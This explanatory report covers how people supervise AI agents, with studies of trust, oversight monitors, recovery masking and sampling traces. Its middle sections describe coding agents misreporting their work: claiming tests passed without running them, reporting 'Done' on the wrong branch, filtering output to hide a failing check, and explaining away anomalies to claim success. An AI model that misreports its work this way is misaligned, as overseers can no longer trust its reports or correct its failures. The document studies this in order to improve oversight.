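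In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planned tasks together with several agents. Their average trust also rose, from 3.6 out of 7 before the task to 5.5 during it, while they often checked intermediate results less in the second half of the session. But they were rushing to finish, so time pressure may explain the decline in checking better than trust does.

### Trust scores that did not change

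In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to measure people's trust in a chatbot as they worked. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law. After each answer, the software updated a score for the person's trust, based mainly on whether they accepted the answer and partly on their ratings. A hidden researcher sometimes made the chatbot's answers worse on purpose.

In 16 of 25 such cases, the person's trust score did not change. The person could have missed the flaw, or noticed it and decided that it did not matter, so the score can't show whether people notice when an AI gets worse. The researchers also judged for themselves how serious each flaw was, and they say their results describe the software rather than its users.

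When the software rated someone's trust in the chatbot as too high, it warned them to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. The trust score stayed the same in 21 of the 26 cases where this warning was the only intervention. A general reminder that errors happen may therefore do little, and a notice of "one error corrected" is roughly that kind of reminder.

The hidden researcher also had the chatbot correct its answers nine times. The trust score rose after five of these corrections and fell after three. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can lower trust by revealing a flaw the person had missed. That would resemble the effect of showing a supervisor a corrected error. However, the researcher chose when to intervene, often soon after trust had fallen, so the changes can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

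### The missing experiment

These studies vary whether a failure is visible, how a trace is displayed, or how much people take part in the work. None of them varies only whether people see the errors that an agent has corrected, and no other published study of agents seems to either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, notes that formal research on how developers oversee agents is still lacking.

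Some studies come close to testing how hiding error correction affects people. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that had given false information kept more credibility when it corrected itself than when an expert or a web page corrected it. But every participant saw the error, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hiding it. In *ReTrace* (2025), some people felt more doubt after seeing a model check itself repeatedly, but the study compared ways of displaying the model's reasoning rather than showing the self-checks to some people and hiding them from others.

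The closest comparison is *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the rubbish. Before and after each video, participants bet two dollars either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers turned these answers into a score from −5 to 5. The score rose by 1.3 points after a video in which the robot succeeded at once. When the robot failed first and then succeeded, it rose by between 0.2 and 1.9 points, depending on the kind of failure, and these differences could be chance. When the robot failed and did not recover, the score fell by 1.6 points on average.

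Seeing a corrected error therefore did little or no harm to people's trust in the robot, but it clearly lowered trust in the human advisor in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The robot study had only about 30 people per video, so it could have missed a modest effect. The largest increase in trust, 1.9 points, came after the robot threw away a reusable thermos and then the bottle. Participants had no reason to care about the thermos, because their winnings depended only on the bottle. A supervisor who judges an agent only by whether it finishes the task could also overlook this kind of damage.

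Nobody in the robot study had to catch a later failure, which an experiment on supervision would need to include. It would show all participants the same recorded runs of a real pipeline, with the same tasks, delivered results and silent failures, and would vary only the reports. One group would read ordinary summaries. A second would also read what the pipeline had corrected and why. A third would read an equally long account of uneventful steps, to separate the effect of the corrections from that of having more to read. Each person should see only one kind of report, because people can't forget corrections they have already read about.

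Some of the silent failures should have the same cause as a corrected error, as the refund error did in the discount task, and others should be unrelated. The results could then distinguish between three effects that corrections might have:

| Effect of seeing corrections | Silent failures with the same cause | Unrelated silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| They show people where to look | Caught more often | No change |
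| They make people more alert | Caught more often | Caught more often |
| They reassure people | Caught less often | Caught less often |

Some failures should come directly after a corrected error and others several tasks later, with each task appearing equally often in each position. This would avoid the uneven mix of tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study and test whether alertness really fades so quickly.

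To measure trust calibration, the experiment would also need pipelines of different reliability. For example, one pipeline could err on 10% of tasks and another on 40%. If each corrected 80% of its errors, they would fail on 2% and 8% of tasks. If seeing corrections improved calibration, people who saw them would trust the second pipeline less than the first, and by a wider margin than people who saw only summaries. If corrections merely made people suspicious, trust in both pipelines would fall by about the same amount.

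The researchers should count how many silent failures people catch, how many correct results they reject and how long they take. They should also ask people to estimate the failure rate, and let them choose, with money at stake, which results to accept unchecked. The experiments need both the estimates and the choices because, as *The Belief Update Gate* warns, people may rely on agents more or less than their stated beliefs suggest.

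Such an experiment would need about 390 opportunities to catch a silent failure in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%. It would need more if several came from the same person. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 in total. If only 1% of tasks failed, as in pipeline A, each group would have to review about 39,000 results. This would take each group nearly 3,800 hours at 5.8 minutes per result, the average time that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent on tasks whose defects they missed.

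Researchers in a laboratory would therefore have to make failures more common, which might make participants more watchful than real supervisors. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which of its developers see the corrections in their everyday work. It would then have to find the silent failures that developers missed, probably by paying experts to check a large sample of the results the developers had accepted.

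## Records of deployed agents and their reports

Most people who supervise agents at work read a message in which the agent describes what it did, and perhaps glance at the changed files. They don't see a list of corrected errors or a carefully designed display of the trace. Researchers have compared such messages with logs of the agents' actions in thousands of real sessions.

### How much of the work a report mentions

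Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions from open-source developers who installed a logging program. They treated the agent's last message as its report and used a language model to split it into separate claims. A program matched each claim that named a file or command to the first logged action involving that file or command, and a language model tried to match the remaining claims.

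On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions. This figure is low in large part because the method let each claim in a report match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a typical report could not have scored above about 7%, even if one of its claims covered edits to 30 files.

When developers later corrected a session's work by changing or removing the agent's code, the session's report had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than other reports did. A supervisor therefore can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign.

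Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted omitted actions but did not count errors, so their figure doesn't show how often reports leave out corrected errors. A report that described four corrected errors and left out 55 uneventful steps would score the same as one that described four uneventful steps and left out every error.

They also found that agents skipped an average of 28% of the steps in their stated plans, and that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Agents often have to leave their plans when they run into errors, so their reports may tend to omit those departures. But the comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing files, and resemblance is hard to judge from four claims.

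Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the logs supported, but the measure failed their validation and they drew no conclusion from it. In a sample of 99 claims, the language model judged 67% to be supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted only 36%. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. The same language model also helped match claims to actions, but its leniency would have made the reports look more complete than they were.

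### False and unsupported claims

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat. One researcher compared each report with the trace that preceded it, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the trace or went beyond what it supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. They apply the 37% only to their sample, not to all of SWE-chat, partly because they could not determine whether some claims were faithful.

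To see what kinds of claim were wrong, they examined 339 that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. Some belong to more than one category:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | "Done", although the agent had pushed the code to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13% | "All clean", although the output showed only that a check had run |
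| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | A definite cause for an audio fault, which no test had isolated |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | "Deployed and healthy", although the health check was for an older version |

Many of these claims accompanied real achievements. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it reported "Done". A list of the errors it had corrected to pass the tests would have made its report more convincing without revealing that the branch was wrong.

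In the "All clean" case, the agent kept only the lines of the checking tool's output that contained the word "Checked", so anyone reading the trace would have seen only those lines. A later check found a formatting error.

The traces often contained the evidence needed to catch these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares reports with traces. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given a one-sentence request instead. But the researchers had used the same traces to decide which claims were unfaithful, so these figures don't cover errors that don't show up in the trace.

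### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers mistakes that developers noticed in 20,574 sessions. More than a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat, so the results overlap with those of the other two studies. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

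The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and written faulty code in 18%. (An episode could fall into more than one category.) Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became rarer overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Part of this growth may come from a shift towards command-line agents, among which misreporting was more common. The rise was not statistically significant within command-line sessions or code-editor sessions taken separately.

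Only 9% of the episodes ended in a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The count leaves out errors that the agent fixed before the developer could see them and object, so the 3% figure doesn't show that agents rarely correct their own errors. In the command-line benchmark described earlier, 71% of successful runs contained an error that the agent had repaired, which suggests that a count of objections can miss many repairs.

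Tang and colleagues also found that a session was more likely to contain an objection if the previous session in the same project had contained one (52%, compared with 34% if it had not). When two consecutive sessions both contained objections, the same types of mistake tended to recur. Faulty code was 1.6 times as likely as usual in the second session if the first had also had it, and botched commands were 4.1 times as likely if the first had also had them.

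One would expect this if persistent faults, like the outdated tax note in the discount task, caused many of the mistakes. Frequent complaints from some developers could also explain the first comparison, but they explain the second less easily because it covers only sessions with complaints. Some projects may also be harder for agents in particular ways. All of these mistakes had reached the developer, so it remains unknown whether errors that agents correct in private recur in the same way.

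### How Claude's recoveries hid faults from Anthropic

The clearest case of masking in a deployed system affected Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The company's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third disrupted how the model's software picked the next word.

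Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting. The company said this was "in part" because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

The company did not describe the mechanism in detail, but self-correction is a plausible one. Many evaluations score only the final answer, so if a fault makes the model write a broken line of code, and the model notices and repairs it, the score stays the same. The temperature in Bainbridge's tank likewise held steady while the valve opened further.

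Recovery was only one of several reasons for the delay. The evaluations were noisy, the symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic gave no estimate of how much each contributed. But one of its remedies fits the masking explanation well. Before deploying new software, it now tests for unexpected characters in the output, which checks for the error directly instead of relying on a drop in the evaluation score.

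The third fault also involved an older kind of masking, in which a workaround for one bug hid a deeper one. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 because a bug sometimes dropped the most likely next word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and the deeper bug took effect. A change to the Boeing 777's software similarly exposed a flaw that the previous version had suppressed.

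Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained of another decline in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes, and error correction by the model does not appear among the reasons for missing them:

| Change | Why Anthropic did not stop it |
|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
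| 26 March: a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | It began only after a session had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions |
| 16 April: an instruction to write less | The first set of evaluations showed no loss, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one test |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, and the tests were too narrow to catch the third. Only the deletion bug was masked, by a display change that happened to hide it. Together, the two accounts are a reason not to blame self-correction whenever a company is slow to notice a decline.

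The deletion bug did leave a sign outside the agent's results, because it made each request more expensive to process. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The cost of a task, like the number of retries, can rise while the agent still appears to be working normally.

The instruction to write less also shows how little control supervisors may have over what they read. It limited the agent's final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic withdrew it after four days because it made the agent worse at coding. The company did not address in its explanation whether the instruction also left developers with too little information.

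Users were essential to finding the faults in both years. In its incident notice *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs, and it gave users similar credit in 2026. But it had taken weeks to separate their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by its response. A company with millions of users will eventually hear from some who have noticed a problem, but the developer who supervises one pipeline at an online shop doesn't have that many people to report faults.

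### Problems that execution monitoring missed

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied SharpInsight, an agent their team runs that answers business questions in Chinese. They compared execution monitoring, which records whether each step ran, how long it took and whether an answer arrived, with other evidence about the agent. They selected 107 sessions, deliberately including many difficult ones. Claude Opus 5.5 answered specific questions about each session, such as whether the user had repeated a request, and fixed rules turned the answers into flags.

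The method flagged 55 sessions, but the checks on execution flagged only six of them. Another 27 were flagged only because of what users experienced, such as having to repeat a request, restore lost context or give up. In these sessions, the agent's status data showed a normal run. The evidence of trouble was in the user's next message, which a trace of only the agent's steps would have left out.

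Execution monitoring missed many problems even of the kind it covers. Its rules raised no false alarms, but they caught only a third of the execution problems that Claude found by reading the sessions.

A complete record is of little use if the reviewer sees only a small part of it. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first showed Claude only the beginning and end of long answers. For the agent's longest reports, this was typically about 6% of the text. Claude judged 18 of 20 such reports free of contradictions when it read the clipped versions, but only one when it read them in full.

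These results come from one agent, and no person checked Claude's judgements against a reliable standard. Some of the contradictions may have been trivial. The sample favoured difficult sessions, so we can't estimate how common problems were from the 55 flagged sessions. Still, they show that a supervisor with a dashboard of completed steps could be looking at the wrong evidence, whether or not the pipeline hides its corrections.

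### How a biology laboratory checks its agents

Some people respond to hidden failures by devising their own checks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests coding agents on routine research tasks. The team runs the agents without watching them live, then examines their results, traces and logs.

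In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

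A list of corrected errors would not have included the shortcut. Like a latent fault, it was harmless with these flies but likely to give a wrong answer with others.

But reading every step takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, more than 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The lead researcher therefore also uses quicker checks that draw on knowledge of the subject. In another task, agents had to work out when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The researcher began with a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

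This check can miss indexing errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

Supervisors in other fields could devise similar checks. The developer of the discount codes, for example, could test whether any refund exceeds what the customer paid. That test would have exposed the tax error even if the developer had no trace or list of corrections. But someone has to think of the test, which most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to do. Testing agents is also the laboratory team's job, so the team can spend more time on checks than most supervisors can. The fieldwork shows what skilled people can do but doesn't measure how often supervisors do it.

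### Masking that nobody noticed

Field records over-represent problems that someone noticed. Tang and colleagues could count a mistake only if a developer objected to it, and Anthropic began investigating after users complained. Ren and Ahn point out that the first users to leave are those an agent has silently failed, so a lack of complaints is not evidence of success.

A rough comparison of two of the studies suggests that at least two in five unfaithful reports drew no recorded objection. Yang and colleagues sampled one report per session and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of them. For their analysis of admitted mistakes, they started with 1,221 objections to misreported work that Tang and colleagues had identified. Even if each objection came from a different session, they would cover only about 21% of the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in Tang and colleagues' data. Some developers may have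 noticed the unfaithful claim and quietly fixed the problem, or thought it too minor to mention.

That estimate concerns false claims, which can occur with or without masking. None of these studies both counted the errors that agents corrected before reporting and checked the results that developers accepted, so they can't show how often internal correction hid a fault that mattered. Anthropic's 2025 account shows that masking happens in deployed systems, but the company learned of the faults because Claude's recoveries were incomplete. If Claude had fully compensated for the faults, users would have had nothing to complain about, and the faults could have remained until something weakened the recovery.

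## Tests of ways to keep corrected errors visible

When an agent fully compensates for a fault, the fault causes recoveries but no failures. Supervisors could count these recoveries, set an alert on their rate, practise on known errors, or read a random sample of traces. Except for counting, these methods come mostly from other fields, such as process control and airport security. Researchers have tried parts of these methods on AI agents, but no published study seems to have tested whether any of them helps supervisors judge how much to trust a pipeline.

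### Counting recovered runs separately

Most benchmarks sort runs into successes and failures. *LEAF*, the robot benchmark in which most first-attempt successes contained a repaired error, sorts them into four groups. In a clean success, the agent completes the task on its first attempt without an error. In an in-attempt recovery, it makes an error but repairs it and still completes the task on the first attempt. In a cross-attempt recovery, the first attempt fails and the second or third succeeds. In a failure, no attempt succeeds. The table shows how many of each agent's 120 runs fell into each group, for three of the agents:

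| Agent | Clean success | In-attempt recovery | Cross-attempt recovery | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 52 | 44 | 16 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 51 | 33 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 39 | 42 | 21 |

GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus 5.5 both succeeded on 57 first attempts (47.5%), but Opus did so without an error three times as often. Someone who counted only first-attempt successes would miss this difference. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of supervision. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

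A company could use similar groups on a dashboard. Suppose the online shop's pipeline does 100 tasks a month:

| Month | Clean successes | Recovered successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 82 | 14 | 4 | 96% |
| April | 74 | 22 | 4 | 96% |
| May | 65 | 31 | 4 | 96% |
| June | 55 | 41 | 4 | 96% |

The success rate stays the same, although the number of tasks with an error has risen from 18 to 45 a month. The reviewer agent's coverage has risen from 78% to 91%, which offsets the increase, perhaps because the new errors are all of one easy kind. If coverage fell back to 78%, the pipeline would fail on ten tasks a month instead of four.

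The supervisor still has to find out whether the extra recoveries come from a slow database or something more worrying, like an outdated document. Grouping recoveries by source would make the dashboard more useful.

Recovered runs are harder to identify in a deployed pipeline than in a simulator. *LEAF* runs in a simulator, where a program with access to hidden information records when an agent falls into a trap or undoes a finished step. A deployed pipeline has to rely on signs such as retries, failed tests and reviewer objections, so it would count a run as a clean success if a correction left none of these signs.

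It also can't leave the sorting to the agents. In two *LEAF* tasks with errors that were hard to see, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Opus, for example, had to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid. When the robot's arm stopped early, Opus decided the arm had reached the bottom of the box. It released the cube and later reported the placement as verified, though the cubes were lying on the lid.

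Keeping a record of errors may help the agents too. The benchmark's developers wrote instructions telling GPT-6.1-Sol to test its assumptions, recheck finished steps and write a short factual note after each failed attempt. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and it used about 30% fewer tokens. The notes were only one of several changes, so they may not have caused the improvement, and the experiment did not involve supervisors. But if a pipeline already keeps such notes for its agents, showing them to a person takes little extra work.

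### Alerts on rates rather than single events

A supervisor who gets a notice for every corrected error may soon ignore them all, as nurses do with alarms that need no action. An alert on the rate of corrections would interrupt the supervisor much less often. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers who keep services running, similarly advises setting an internal target stricter than the one promised to users, so that engineers can deal with chronic problems before users notice.

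The owners of pipeline A might promise that no more than two tasks in 100 will fail, and also set an alert to investigate whenever 28 or more in 100 need a correction. At the usual rate of 19 corrections per 100 tasks, this alert would go off by chance in less than 2% of batches. If the worker's error rate doubled, the alert would miss the change less than 2% of the time. An alert set at three failures per 100 tasks would go off by chance in 8% of batches and miss the same doubling about two-thirds of the time, even if the supervisor noticed every failure. But the alert on corrections would not catch a worsening reviewer agent, because corrections would then fall slightly.

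Google also warns that averages can hide problems. An average of one retry per task could mean that every task needs one retry, or that one task in 20 needs 20 retries and the rest need none.

Retry limits are a simpler safeguard. AWS recommends a retry budget with two levels, a cap within each run and a shared limit for all runs. Once runs reach the shared limit, a "circuit breaker" blocks further retries. The limits are mainly meant to stop retries from overwhelming a struggling service, but they also restrict how long retries can hide a growing problem. However, some tasks will fail, or go to a person, when one more retry would have been enough.

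Rates take time to measure, so an alert on them can't stop a single irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) proposes automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen and either stop the agent or call a person when something looks wrong. The nonprofit thinks these monitors matter most when the stakes are high, the actions are hard to undo, and the agent has broad abilities, such as choosing its own tools. It acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people or miss critical failures. The software described earlier that blocked failed tool results is a small, tested example of this kind of monitor.

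The amount of computation monitoring requires may be the easier problem to solve. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for one of its safety monitors from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what that check flagged. But a monitor also needs records to analyze, and a later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that current agent frameworks don't consistently produce them.

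People may be too slow to act on an alert. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. They also calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers handled 50 a week, clearing them would take years, although reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency.

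### Training people with failures

Warning people that a system makes mistakes seems to do much less than letting them experience some. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for half the students and missed two for the other half.

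In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The warned students had apparently learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training, which has the advantage that a miss there does no harm.

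However, the students learned to look out only for the kind of failure they had experienced. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Some of those who followed it had looked at all the information that contradicted it. Conversely, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had missed.

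The exact percentages are uncertain because the analysis included only 23 students. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training can't prevent people from relying uncritically on decision aids. The experiments are compatible with this conclusion if training helps only with the failures it includes. For example, a developer who had practised on agents that misreport test results might still overlook a missing refund rule.

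The closest evidence with AI agents comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. Their participants fixed more silent defects after learning which ones they had missed, but practice may explain part of the improvement.

### Planting known errors in real work

Airport screeners continue to get this kind of exposure on the job. Because real weapons are rare in baggage, the scanner's software adds pictures of weapons to some of the X-ray images, and tells the screener after each response that the threat was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain if they catch too few, and must pass a test before they return to work.

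The 88% may not apply to real weapons, because screeners might learn to recognise the fakes instead. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the planted images, they judged about a third unrealistic, for instance because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was much higher for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%).

Becker and colleagues found that planting targets can also help people find real ones. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched for two rare letters. The students found 68% of them in ordinary sessions and 76% when the researchers added displays with known targets, without raising more false alarms. But the added displays made up a quarter of the displays in those sessions, which would be a heavy burden in real work. In another experiment, planting only one of the two letters did not help people detect the other.

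A pipeline's own corrected errors would make realistic test material. The software could show the supervisor the version the reviewer agent rejected, wait for a verdict and then reveal the correction. However, the reviewer agent can catch these errors, and the letter experiment suggests that practising on them might not help supervisors find the kinds the agent misses.

Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would teach operators to distrust the computer, which might also apply here. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

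A labelled test largely avoids this problem because the system has not become less reliable. Suppose the owners of pipeline A plant errors in four of every 100 results, so the supervisor receives about five wrong results instead of one. If nobody says which errors are planted, the supervisor could reasonably conclude that the pipeline fails on 5% of tasks. If the software identifies each planted error after the supervisor's verdict and then removes it, the supervisor can still estimate the true rate of 1%. Every planted error has to be removed, since a planted bug left in the code would be a real failure.

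Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many failures a supervisor misses. If the supervisor catches six of ten planted errors and three real failures, there were probably about five real failures. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the owners should plant them before the reviewer agent checks the work and count only those that get past it.

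Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI companies, the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. They point out that US regulators already require comparable tests of clinical laboratories, which must process samples without being told the known results. Apollo Research, which is behind the proposal, has planted failures in the traces of real agents to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published such a test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors. The results would probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

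Google went further and caused real failures in Chubby, an internal service that helps other programs coordinate their use of shared resources. Chubby had been available more often than Google promised, and its users had come to rely on that, so Google planned outages. This is close to what Bainbridge opposed, but here Google wanted to reduce users' trust, because they trusted the service more than its owners thought they should.

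The owners of a pipeline could copy this by switching off the reviewer agent for a day. In pipeline A, 20 of every 100 results would then be wrong, so the supervisor would have to know about the test and check every result. The owners could learn much the same from a record of corrected errors, at less risk.

### Reading a random sample of traces

Counts and alerts depend on something in the pipeline detecting an error. A person who reads randomly chosen traces can also find errors that nothing detected, but may have to read many. The table gives the chance that a random sample from pipeline A contains at least one example of each event:

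| Event | 10 traces | 50 traces | 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected error (19% of tasks) | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Failure after coverage drops to 75% (5%) | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |
| Failure at normal coverage (1%) | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| One rare kind of failure (0.1%) | 1% | 5% | 26% |

A small sample is a good way to learn what a pipeline corrects, if the traces record the corrections, but a poor way to find rare failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited work would fail. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance would be 16%. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), very low error rates are practically impossible to rule out without an extremely large sample.

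These calculations assume that the reader recognises every error. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people with the original trace spotted 13 of 24 wrong answers. At that rate, a supervisor who read 300 traces from pipeline A would have an 80% chance of finding a failure, rather than 95%. To reach 95%, they would have to read about 550 traces, which would take 46 hours at five minutes each.

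The number of traces people read matters much more than the share of the total. If they read 50 random traces and find no failures, they can rule out only failure rates above about 6%, whether the pipeline produced 5,000 traces or 50 million. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the 50–100 million transcripts that its agents produce each week on one internal platform. A bigger problem than the small share is that staff read transcripts that automated monitors have flagged, which can't show how often the monitors miss something.

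Random samples can also miss failures concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose refunds make up 2% of the shop's tasks and half of them go wrong. The pipeline then fails on 1% of tasks, and a sample of 50 traces would contain only one refund on average. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) found a similar problem with models that pick the most promising of many designs. A guarantee based on 120 random checks held for designs in general, but in some settings it failed for up to 99% of the designs the model picked. When the researchers aimed the same number of checks at the picked designs, the guarantee failed for at most 15%.

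Supervisors can use corrected errors, like the one on the checkout page, to decide which tasks to check. But suspicious tasks usually fail more often than the rest, so supervisors should still check some tasks at random to estimate the overall failure rate.

Storing every trace can be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network engineers, who may log only one data packet in 1,000. If a pipeline stored traces at that rate, supervisors would still have a random sample, but when they later discovered a failure, they would almost never have the trace that explained it. The pipeline's owners could instead keep a short record of every correction, with its cause where known, and store full traces for a random sample of tasks and for tasks with irreversible actions.
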